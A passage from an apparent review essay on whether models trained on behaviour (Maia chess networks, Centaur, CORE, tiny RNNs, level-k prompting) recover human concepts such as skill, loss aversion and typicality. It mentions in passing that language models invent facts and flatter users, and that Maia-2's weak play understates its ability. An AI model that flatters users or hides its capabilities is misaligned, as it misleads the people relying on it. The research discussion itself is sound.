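A model could identify a player from a habit, such as always choosing the same rare opening, without representing a style that anybody would recognise. A category such as "attacking player" has to group people who choose different openings but take similar risks later. Results also vary between studies. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that adapting Maia-2 to individual players improved its accuracy by only 0.5%, and concluded that move prediction is a poor way to measure style. Researchers could look for styles by removing the openings and checking whether players whom experts describe as attacking still have similar embeddings.

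### Skill in a model that saw only moves

Skill is easier to test because chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results. A player rated 200 points above her opponent wins about 75% of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks of the type used for language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and were given no ratings, rules or pictures of the board.

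Karvonen trained linear probes to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. So the network had learned something about skill, although the task left out the middle range, where most of the games were. A probe that estimated the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

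To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen subtracted its average activity in 2,000 games by weaker players from its average activity in 2,000 games by stronger ones. He then added this "skill vector" to the network's activity, or subtracted it, while the network played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. The network played 5,000 games in each condition.

| Win rate of the larger network | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
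|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The falls could mean that the change just damaged the network, although over 98% of its moves remained legal. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more convincing, because random damage is unlikely to make a network play better. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the kind of moves weak players make, and that the skill vector counteracts this. There was less room for improvement in the standard position, because the network had learned from players who were mostly stronger than it was.

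This is among the best evidence that a model can learn a human category of people from behaviour alone. But no player chose the 20 random moves, so the direction may represent how good the moves in this game have been so far, rather than how good the player is. The two usually go together, but they differ when a strong player makes a careless blunder early in the game. A network that represents her skill should then still predict good moves from her, while one that represents only the quality of the game so far should predict more mistakes.

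### How Maia imitates a weak player

The later Maia models receive the players' ratings as input, so finding skill represented inside them would not show that they learned the concept themselves. They are still useful for studying how a model predicts the mistakes of weaker players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original Maia's separate networks for different ratings with a single model. A realistic model should become steadily more likely to predict the correct move as the rating rises. The original Maia did this in 1% of a sample of positions, and Maia-2 did it in 27%. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test.

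A model could imitate a beginner by failing to represent threats on the board, or by representing them and predicting that the beginner will ignore them. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations on Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. They used over a million positions where the model predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained linear probes at all 11 rating levels. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point between levels. Probes trained at one level also worked at the others.

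The researchers then tried to recover the best moves at low ratings. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's representation into a choice of move, separately for each of 71 concepts. In another, they used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen latents associated with the relevant concept.

| Share of best moves | Ratings below 1200 | Ratings of 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
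| Unchanged model | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random latents strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Relevant latents strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| New last layer | 82.8% | 91.2% |

A last layer trained only on representations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest ratings. But the new layers resemble large probes and were trained with the right answers, so they may have learned to find good moves in ways that the original model never does. The autoencoder result doesn't have this problem, because the original last layer still chose the moves. It shows that these concepts can affect the model's predictions and that the effect isn't due to strengthening just any latents.

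Maia-2's design also makes it likely that the model will still represent the concepts when it predicts the moves of low-rated players. One part of the network extracts features of the board without using the rating, which then affects how later layers combine those features. A model that received the rating at the start might behave differently.

A beginner who leaves her queen where her opponent can take it has often not noticed the threat. Maia-2 can predict her move while representing the threat she missed. This makes sense, since it is hard to predict which threats beginners will overlook without detecting them. So when Maia-2 predicts a low-rated player's move, its representation of the position is not a good guide to how the player sees it. Jiao and colleagues add that anyone who judged such a model by its weak play would underestimate what it can do.

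Other studies found that concepts do change with skill. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that in networks trained to imitate players of different strengths, many concepts become easier to decode as the players' skill increases. This would be unsurprising if each level had its own network, as in the original Maia, because concepts that beginners rarely act on are less useful for predicting beginners' moves. Tang and colleagues also found that Maia-2's overall evaluation of a position varies with the rating. This is compatible with the other result on Maia-2, because the 172 concepts describe only the current board, whereas evaluation depends on what might happen next.

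Training a model to win may lead it further from human concepts than training it to predict people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. In Maia-2, which was trained to predict human moves, probe accuracy hardly changed between the two layers Jiao and colleagues tested. The studies used different concepts and networks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

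### Do better players think deeper inside the network?

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how Maia-3's computation changes with the rating. The network has eight layers, each with 16 components called attention heads. He removed each head in turn, measured how much the score of a given move changed, and calculated the average depth of the effect:

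depth = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased for every type of move. It rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. It also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for blunders, to which the model assigned lower probability at higher ratings, so the increase is not only due to the model assigning higher probability to good moves.

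Litman notes a parallel with human players, who plan further ahead as they become more expert. But a layer of a network doesn't correspond to a move of lookahead. If the extra depth reflected planning, we would expect it to increase more for puzzles that require more planning. Instead, it increased by similar amounts for checkmates in one, two and three moves, and varied more with the type of move. The model matches how people play at different ratings, but this result gives little reason to think it reproduces how their thinking changes.

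### What carries over from chess to poker

Chess players can see the whole board but not each other's skill or plans. Karvonen's result is therefore relevant to poker, because it shows that a network can infer a hidden fact about players from their moves. This would probably take more games in poker, since luck can make a bad player look good for a long time.

We can learn much less about bluffing from the chess results. As Facebook pointed out when it presented Pluribus, a good chess move is good however often a player chooses it, while the value of a bluff depends on how often the player also bets strong hands. A chess model can predict most moves without representing what one player believes about facts that only the other can see.

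None of the poker programs above learned from people. A model trained on poker hands played by people might pick up habits that self-play wouldn't produce, such as bluffing more after a large loss, but its data still wouldn't include the players' intentions. Records of the board game Diplomacy would be more useful. Players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, so the records show both what a player promised and what she did. Meta's program Cicero learned partly from such records. A probe could test whether such a model separates promises that a player will keep from those she will break. But some broken promises would be changes of mind rather than lies, and researchers would have to tell the two apart before they could say that the model represents deception.

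### Guessing what another person will guess

Players who move at the same time have to predict each other without seeing a previous move. In the 11–20 game, two players each request an amount of money in that range and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who expects 20 asks for 19, and someone who expects 19 asks for 18. Behavioural economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning.

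Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, wrote instructions telling the language model GPT-4o to reason at different levels. They chose the mixture of instructions that best reproduced fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. They designed 883,320 new games, with different ranges, bonuses and ways of dividing the money, and had 4,500 people play 1,500 of them, chosen at random.

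| Compared with | Probability given to people's actual choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the instructions | 1.54 times as much |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a theory in which people assume that others reason fewer steps | 1.48 times as much |
| Game-theoretic equilibrium | 1.38 times as much |

The numbers are averages over the games. Instructions based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched people's choices in one version of the 11–20 game, but failed in others. Levels of reasoning therefore seem to capture something about people that carries over between games. But the instructed model also beat a formal theory based on a similar idea, so some of its success probably came from other things GPT-4o had learned about people.

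The researchers described these levels in words to a model that had learned from general text, so the study does not show that a model would learn them without being told about them. A network trained only on people's choices would be a better test. Suppose it were given the choice of someone who asked for 18 in the original game. If it represented her as a two-step reasoner, it should predict a two-step choice from her in a game with different rules, even where that choice is not two below the maximum.

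## Do models of psychology experiments recover psychologists' concepts?

Manning and Horton described levels of reasoning to GPT-4o in words. Other researchers have trained models on people's choices in experiments and then checked whether the models contain concepts from psychology, such as loss aversion or a learning rate. Some of these models are small networks that have never processed English text, while others are language models whose training text probably included a lot of psychology, which makes it harder to tell where a concept came from.

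### A value curve from 13,000 gambles

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains.

Suppose a gain of *x* dollars has a value of √*x* and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2√*x*. A sure gain of $50 is then worth about 7.1, while a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth 5, so a person takes the sure gain. A sure loss of $50 is worth about −14.1, while a 50% chance of losing $100 is worth −10, so the same person gambles. A graph of these values looks like a stretched S that is steeper for losses.

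Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, published over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 decision problems. In a later analysis on this scale, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used networks constrained to take the form of decision theories, as they describe in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. Many such theories score a gamble by adding up its possible outcomes:

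score = Σ π(*p*) × *u*(*x*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the value of an outcome and π(*p*) is the weight people give to its probability. Kahneman and Tversky had to propose shapes for the two curves, but a network can learn them from people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) summarises the finding that the learned value curve had prospect theory's S shape, but that the value people gave to an outcome also depended on its context in a way that none of the 21 existing theories captured.

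The S shape is good evidence for prospect theory, since the choices could have produced a different curve. The existence of a value curve is not the same kind of finding, because any theory of this form includes one. The effect of context also weakens the concept of a value curve. If the value of $50 depends on what else is on offer, no single curve describes how a person values money. According to *To each their own theory*, the most accurate model in the study applies traditionally competing explanations to different kinds of problem.

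*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that, with the full data set, an unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. So the theories leave something out, but accuracy alone can't show whether that network computes anything like *u*(*x*). Bourgin's team thought that ordinary networks needed more data than psychologists usually have, so they first trained theirs on artificial choices generated by cognitive models. If such a network contained a value curve, the curve might have come from those models and not from people.

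### Strategies in networks of one to four units

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks with very few units, which made the search inside them much easier. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one trial to the next, and each unit holds one of them. The researchers trained networks to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six tasks where the subject learns from rewards.

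In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. One gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point the two probabilities swap without warning. Psychologists have two main accounts of how an animal might learn this. In simple reinforcement learning, the animal keeps a running value for each option and updates only the one it chose. In the Bayesian account, it works out the probability that A is currently the better option. An unrewarded choice of A has the same effect on this probability as a rewarded choice of B, because each is 30% likely if A is better and 70% likely if B is. Each therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 3/7.

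A network with one unit has a single preference, which the researchers wrote as

*L* = log(P(A) / P(B))

They plotted the change in *L* after each kind of outcome against the value of *L* beforehand. For one monkey, the graph looked much more like one that reinforcement learning would produce. Unrewarded choices pushed the preference towards indifference, and a failure with A did not count as a success with B.

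In the textbook model, the learning rate is fixed, so a graph of the change in an expectation against the expectation itself is a straight line. The monkey's network produced curves, which suggests that its learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred one option. In a network with two units, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

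This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can recover a psychological concept from behaviour. The networks weren't trained on text, so they couldn't have taken the idea of a learning rate from it. In a one-unit network, the information that can be decoded from the unit is also what the network uses, because its prediction depends on nothing else that it remembers. The researchers also checked the method on artificial subjects. The networks predicted these subjects' choices as accurately as the models that had generated them, and the best network had the same number of changing quantities as the true model.

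The results for people are harder to interpret. Participants made only 150–200 choices each, too few to train a separate network for each person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each participant. The best small networks had 5–20 units, although those with two to four still beat classical models with as many changing quantities. In a task with four options, a reward sometimes lowered the learned value of options the person hadn't chosen. The classical models also use learned values, but their rules for updating them did not allow for this.

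### Centaur, a language model trained on 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took almost the opposite approach. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result. During training, they kept Llama's original parameters fixed, adjusted only a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number, and calculated the loss only on the participants' responses.

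The table gives the average prediction error for people whose data Centaur was not trained on. The error on one choice is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
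| Three options in a task that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

An error of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the actual choice, and an error of 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' model in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison in the third row is less fair, because psychologists' models need parameters for each task and Binz and colleagues took these from the version with two options. The resulting predictions were only slightly better than giving each of the three options an equal chance, which would produce an error of 1.10.

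The second row uses the two-step task, as do several later studies. A participant picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other spaceship's planet. Suppose a participant finds treasure after one of these rare flights. Someone who repeats what worked will pick the same spaceship again, which psychologists call model-free learning. Someone who thinks about where the spaceships usually go will pick the other spaceship, which psychologists call model-based learning. Psych-101 included the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

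None of these results shows that Centaur contains a psychological concept. Binz and colleagues did not search its representations for concepts such as model-based learning, and they mention sparse autoencoders only as a tool for future work.

They did use Centaur's predictions to improve a theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, rated them positively. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

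score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (ratings weighted equally)

If only the best expert likes one product and only the two worst like the other, the new formula gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 2 − 1.625σ, so it picks the first if σ is above about 0.62. The either-or rule always picks the second. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7, compared with 181.7 for the either-or rule and 72.5 for Centaur. However, the concepts in the formula came from DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers, who used Centaur only to find the choices they had failed to explain.

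### What the brain recordings show

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's representations predict brain activity. They used data from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in versions of the two-step task that were new to Centaur, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a linear regression to predict the recorded activity from Centaur's representations, and tested it on a held-out part of the session. Centaur's representations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer. A conventional cognitive model did much worse than either.

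The regression works as a probe with brain activity as its label. It shows that training on choices made some information related to brain activity easier to read from the model, but it doesn't identify that information, which could be the value of each spaceship or only whether the person had just found treasure. The cognitive model's poor result is not surprising, since the regression gets only a few numbers from it and a great many from Centaur.

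In a second comparison, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant in any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that training on experiments had not worsened the match on unrelated material, and the result supports that limited conclusion.

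Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that models not trained on these tasks can also match brain recordings closely. They warn against inferring a shared mechanism from the match, because a model and a person doing the same task will have related internal states for many reasons. Their result undermines the idea that only Centaur matches the recordings well. It is less of a problem for the comparison with Llama, since Binz and colleagues claimed only that further training improved the match.

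### Does Centaur need to know what the task is?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model might predict the next choice from the pattern of earlier ones, without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu tested this on four experiments in 2025 by giving Centaur only the history of choices. Liu and Ding also used four experiments, but removed or changed the instructions. According to Oh and Gobet, Centaur kept most of its accuracy.

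Oh and Gobet then ran a broader version with eight smaller models, which they had trained on Psych-101 in the same way. They removed information from the text of 27 experiments in stages. In one stage they kept the form of every sentence but hid its content, so that "a small white triangle" became "a shape" and a number of points became "some points". They measured the share of the model's learned information that remained:

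*R* = (log *k* − error with text removed) / (log *k* − error with full text)

Here *k* is the number of options and log *k* is the error from guessing. With two options, guessing gives an error of 0.69. If the error rises from 0.44 to 0.48 when the instructions are missing, then *R* = 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84.

| What the model received | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
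| Minimal instructions, with the content of stimuli and results hidden | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

The models therefore relied heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Oh and Gobet confirmed Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. They attribute Xie and Zhu's result to the two tasks those researchers had examined, which involved a sequence of choices and turned out not to be typical.

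Oh and Gobet conclude that the history of choices is not enough to predict people, but their test shows only which information these models use, not how much information each source contains. A negative *R* means that the models did worse than guessing. The models had never seen text with the content hidden, and they seem to have made confident but wrong predictions. A model trained from the start on choice histories alone might do considerably better.

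Two other results support their main point. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and earlier sets of objects had no bearing on the next. When Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials, the models' predictions hardly changed. In another experiment, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and the order of trials did affect the predictions. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur itself on nine studies in which programmers answered questions about code. Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier trials and responses, and gained more from information about the task.

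A model can use the content of a task without having a psychologist's concept of how people do it. Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, which would show how much a theory could improve. They don't regard the models themselves as theories. They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, only three of their 14 models beat a language model with 14 billion parameters that had no extra training on people's choices. If training on choices had taught the models general principles of human thought, we would expect more of them to do well on new experiments.

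### Centaur as a simulated participant

In the tests so far, the model predicts each choice after seeing the person's actual earlier choices. Simulation is harder because the model continues from its own choices, so small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to simulate participants in three kinds of experiment. In a task with two uncertain options, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. In the two-step task, the simulated participants varied as people do, with some purely model-free, some purely model-based and others a mixture.

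In the third experiment, participants had to predict another player's moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the player was human and 35% when it was an artificial player with matched statistics. People showed the same difference. Centaur may therefore have learned expectations about human players that people share, although the result doesn't show what those expectations are.

Da Pelo and colleagues repeated the behavioural test with language models that had no special training on the two-step task, only a description of how it works, supplied by a search system. Some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, so the two-step result can't show what training on ten million choices added. But their finding doesn't show that Centaur lacks the concept of model-based learning, since the other models could have it too.

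Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, raise a problem with all these comparisons. Centaur processes a written version of each experiment, while many of the original participants saw pictures and had to respond within a time limit. In a go/no-go task, for instance, a person has to press a button quickly at one signal and hold back at another. Nobody had given the written versions to people. If people behaved differently with the text, Centaur would be simulating behaviour from a different experiment than the one it was given.

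### Prediction without a mechanism

Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur contains no mechanism expressed in psychological terms, so it can't develop into a theory of how people think. A theory should rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory of memory would let people remember long lists better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues expect that Centaur could learn this pattern as easily as the real one. They add that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. However, Binz and colleagues trained only about 105 million new parameters, or roughly ten per choice, and tested Centaur on people it had not seen. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain Centaur's accuracy, but fitting human behaviour is weaker evidence for a model that could fit almost any behaviour.

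Da Pelo and colleagues call the underlying mistake the ascription fallacy, which is explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. Centaur was trained to match human responses. Many different internal processes could produce that match, so we can't infer from the match which one Centaur has.

Both papers give good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind. They don't settle whether it contains psychologists' concepts, because a network can learn a mechanism that nobody designed. Ji-An and colleagues found something close to reinforcement learning in networks that had started with random parameters. To test Centaur in the same way, researchers would look for the values of the two spaceships in its representations, then change them to see whether its choices change accordingly.

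### CORE, a model made of named principles

Two of Centaur's creators, Binz and Schulz, have since built CORE, a model that meets part of the objection (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). It has 452,608 parameters and learned from 7,036,442 choices in 137 experiments, without any general text. It has six memory layers. At each step, a layer retrieves what it has stored for the current situation, compares this with the new input, and stores the difference. Old memories fade at a rate that depends on context.

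If *m* is what the memory returns for the current situation after some fading and *x* is the new input, the update works out as

new *m* = *m* + β × (*x* − *m*)

Psychologists use this same rule to describe learning from outcomes, with β as the learning rate. CORE applies it to every part of a written transcript, not just to rewards, and computes a new β at each step.

CORE's average error on held-out choices was about 0.44, compared with 0.55 for a transformer of similar design and 0.65 for Centaur. It beat the transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47. The comparison with Centaur gives CORE an advantage, because CORE had trained on other participants from the same studies, while Binz and Schulz do not report retraining Centaur on this newer collection. The transformer is the fairer comparison, although it and CORE divided the text into different units.

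CORE's designers gave it a learning rate, so how the learning rate behaves is more informative than its presence. Bayesian theories predict that it should fall as a person gathers evidence, and nothing in CORE's design requires this. Binz and Schulz examined 17 experiments in which participants played a series of separate games. In the second-to-last layer, the learning rate fell on average during a game in 89 of 128 dimensions. In 94 of the 128, memories lasted less time at the boundary between games than at the end of a game, which fits a theory that people reset their picture of events when something new begins. These patterns are real but far from universal, and the clearest graphs in the paper come from single dimensions chosen for showing the strongest effect.

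The effect of removing one principle at a time varied widely. The error on held-out choices rose by 38% with one layer instead of six, by 5% without fading, and by less than 2% when CORE stored the input itself instead of the difference between input and memory. That difference is a prediction error, one of the best-established concepts in the psychology of learning, so it is surprising that CORE predicted people almost as well without it. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but a concept's presence in a successful model is evidently weak support for the concept unless the model does clearly worse without it.

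Binz and Schulz also simulated CORE in full experiments and checked for 67 effects that the original studies reported. It reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 about exploration but only seven of 12 about language and social judgment. For example, it did not reproduce the effect of wording on moral dilemmas. Binz and Schulz suggest that such tasks depend on knowledge from outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks. CORE, which has no mechanism for planning, also did not reproduce a sign of model-based planning in one two-step experiment. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that they have no theory of how CORE computes its learning rates and what it looks up, so part of the model is as hard to interpret as any other network.

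### What happens to a logical distinction after training on people

Another way to test a concept is to build it into a network and see whether the network keeps it after training on human data. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model. That model starts with a large set of possible rules, favours simple ones, and drops those that conflict with the examples. They then trained the network further on people's answers.

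In one task, a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and people guess which others it might produce. After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and only 0.05 to "even numbers". Most people miss the multiples of 6. After training on people, the network's answers fitted "even numbers" with a weight of 0.46. They also partly fitted "numbers ending in 6", so the network had learned a grouping that people use even though the Bayesian model rules it out outright because 78 ends in 8. On new examples, the network's answers had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

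Another task used 108 logical concepts. Some are Boolean, meaning here that each object can be classified on its own, as with "blue or a circle". Others require comparing an object with the rest of the set, as with "the largest blue object". When Lake and colleagues plotted the network's internal activity in two dimensions, the two kinds were largely separate before the network was trained on data from people. Afterwards they were closer together and overlapped more, and the simplest rules, such as "blue", took up more of the plot. The network also predicted people's responses much better. This suggests that the distinction matters more to logicians than to participants, who may treat "the largest blue object" as roughly "blue".

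The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because its axes mostly reflect the network's answers. The horizontal position correlated at 0.97 with the probability of answering "yes", and the vertical position, which separated the two kinds of concept, correlated at 0.87 with how uncertain the answer was. Lake and colleagues also labelled each point with the rule that best fitted the network's answers. A change in people's confidence could therefore make the two kinds of concept look less separate even if the network still represented the distinction in other dimensions, since the two plotted account for only 54% of the variation. Training a probe for Boolean concepts before and after the network learns from the human data would help to show whether it keeps the distinction.

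### Psychology in the training text

Language models can name psychological concepts without having learned them from anyone's choices. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model wrote out its reasoning before predicting how people would choose between gambles. The mechanisms it named included prospect theory, with a count of 113, and utility theory, with 23. Oh and Gobet report that in work of this kind by Zhu and colleagues, the written reasoning affected the accuracy of the predictions. But the model must have taken the name "prospect theory" from its training text, and it may have taken the S-shaped curve from that text too.

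The behaviour can also appear without training on choices. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, decisions with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option. According to its subtitle, prospect theory "emerges" in such models. If so, finding loss aversion in Centaur would not show that it came from Psych-101, because Llama could already have learned it from textbooks or from ordinary writing by people who dislike losses.

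A further complication is that researchers choose the labels. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted the latents of sparse autoencoders into 270 groups according to which tasks activated them. They gave the groups names such as "contradiction analysis" and linked them to a list of cognitive capabilities compiled from the research literature. The names helped to predict which new examples would activate a group, and suppressing the groups linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups. Sun and colleagues also found that different failures, such as inventing facts and flattering the user, had different internal patterns, so a single measure would not capture them all.

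However, these models had learned from general text. The list of capabilities also already divided the mind as psychologists do, so a group of latents that supports several textbook capabilities would still receive a textbook name. Sun and colleagues report that they used their map to improve classical models of human decisions. The improved models predicted held-out choices more accurately, which is a better sign that the map captures something about people.

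Psychologists' ideas influence even a network trained without text, because they shape the experiments that supply its data. Researchers designed the two-step task to separate model-free from model-based learning, and gambles with gains and losses let them measure loss aversion. The experiments in Psych-101 therefore over-represent situations where psychologists' distinctions affect behaviour. If a network recovers those distinctions, this confirms that they help to predict people in such experiments, but not that they would be the best way to describe the same people at work or in a shop.

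Researchers could separate the influence of Llama's original training text from that of human choices by varying the choices. They could train one copy of Llama on real people's choices about gambles and another on the choices of simulated people who weigh gains and losses equally. If both copies contain the same direction for loss aversion, and strengthening it makes both predict that people will reject gambles with possible losses, the concept probably came from the text. If strengthening it affects only the first copy's predictions, the difference came from training on human choices.

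A concept such as loss aversion should also carry over between situations. Someone who turns down gambles because of small possible losses should be reluctant to sell something she owns for what she paid. A model that represented her loss aversion could learn it from the gambles and use it to predict whether she would sell. Researchers can't test this with Psych-101 because, as Oh and Gobet point out, the dataset doesn't track individuals across experiments.

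## Where a category matches, does it have the same shape as the human one?

A model's category can be recognisable to people and still differ from the human one in what belongs to it, which members are typical, and which other categories are most similar to it. Researchers have compared people and models on all three, but the models were nearly always language models or image networks. The results show how categories with the same label can differ, but they are weaker evidence about recommenders or poker programs.

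### Two models with a category for birds

Suppose people rate four animals from 0 to 10 on how good an example of a bird each one is. A researcher compares the ratings with how strongly the "bird" direction in each of two models responds to the same animals. People count the first three animals as birds, and for each model a response above 0.5 counts as "bird". The numbers are invented.

| Animal | People | Model A | Model B |
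|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Owl | 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Penguin | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bat | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Model A agrees with people about which things are birds, but it rates the penguin as the best example. Model B ranks the three birds in the same order as people do, but it leaves the penguin out of the category and includes the bat, perhaps because it has learned something closer to "flying animal". If the researcher had used only robins, owls, trout and chairs, neither error would have shown up.

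A model could also get this whole table right and still relate birds to other animals in an unusual way. Given a robin, a bat and a mouse, many people would pick the robin as the odd one out, because bats and mice are mammals. A model that relies mainly on flight would pick the mouse.

### Typicality ratings from the 1970s

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic sets of human ratings, two of them Rosch's. Together they cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. For example, people had rated an orange as a very typical fruit and a squash as a poor example of one, and a dress as more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

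The researchers took the embeddings of these words from more than 40 language models and used *k*-means clustering to sort them into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the overlap with the human categories from 0, for chance, to 1, for identical groups. Every model beat chance, and the average score across models, using each one's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as models a hundred times its size. GloVe and a similar older method, Word2Vec, did about as well as the language models.

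Shani and colleagues measured typicality by how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with the human ratings. The highest correlation they highlight is 0.38, for BERT. For most Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it was below 0.15. The correlations were even weaker in the layers that sorted items best, and the results in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian were similarly weak.

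Closeness to the word "bird" may be a poor measure of typicality, though. On Rosch's account, a robin is typical because it shares many attributes with other birds, so it might be better to compare "robin" with "sparrow" and "owl". Asking a model can also give a different answer from measuring distances inside it. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used both methods to measure similarity between objects. For Qwen2-VL, which processes pictures as well as text, the model's stated choices correlated with people's judgements at 0.70, but its internal distances correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. So measuring distances may miss some human-like structure, but probably not enough to explain the weak typicality results for text models.

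### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also asked how economically people and models group things. They gave each way of sorting *n* items a score, where lower is better:

score = [log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*꜀ log₂ *n*꜀] + β × spread

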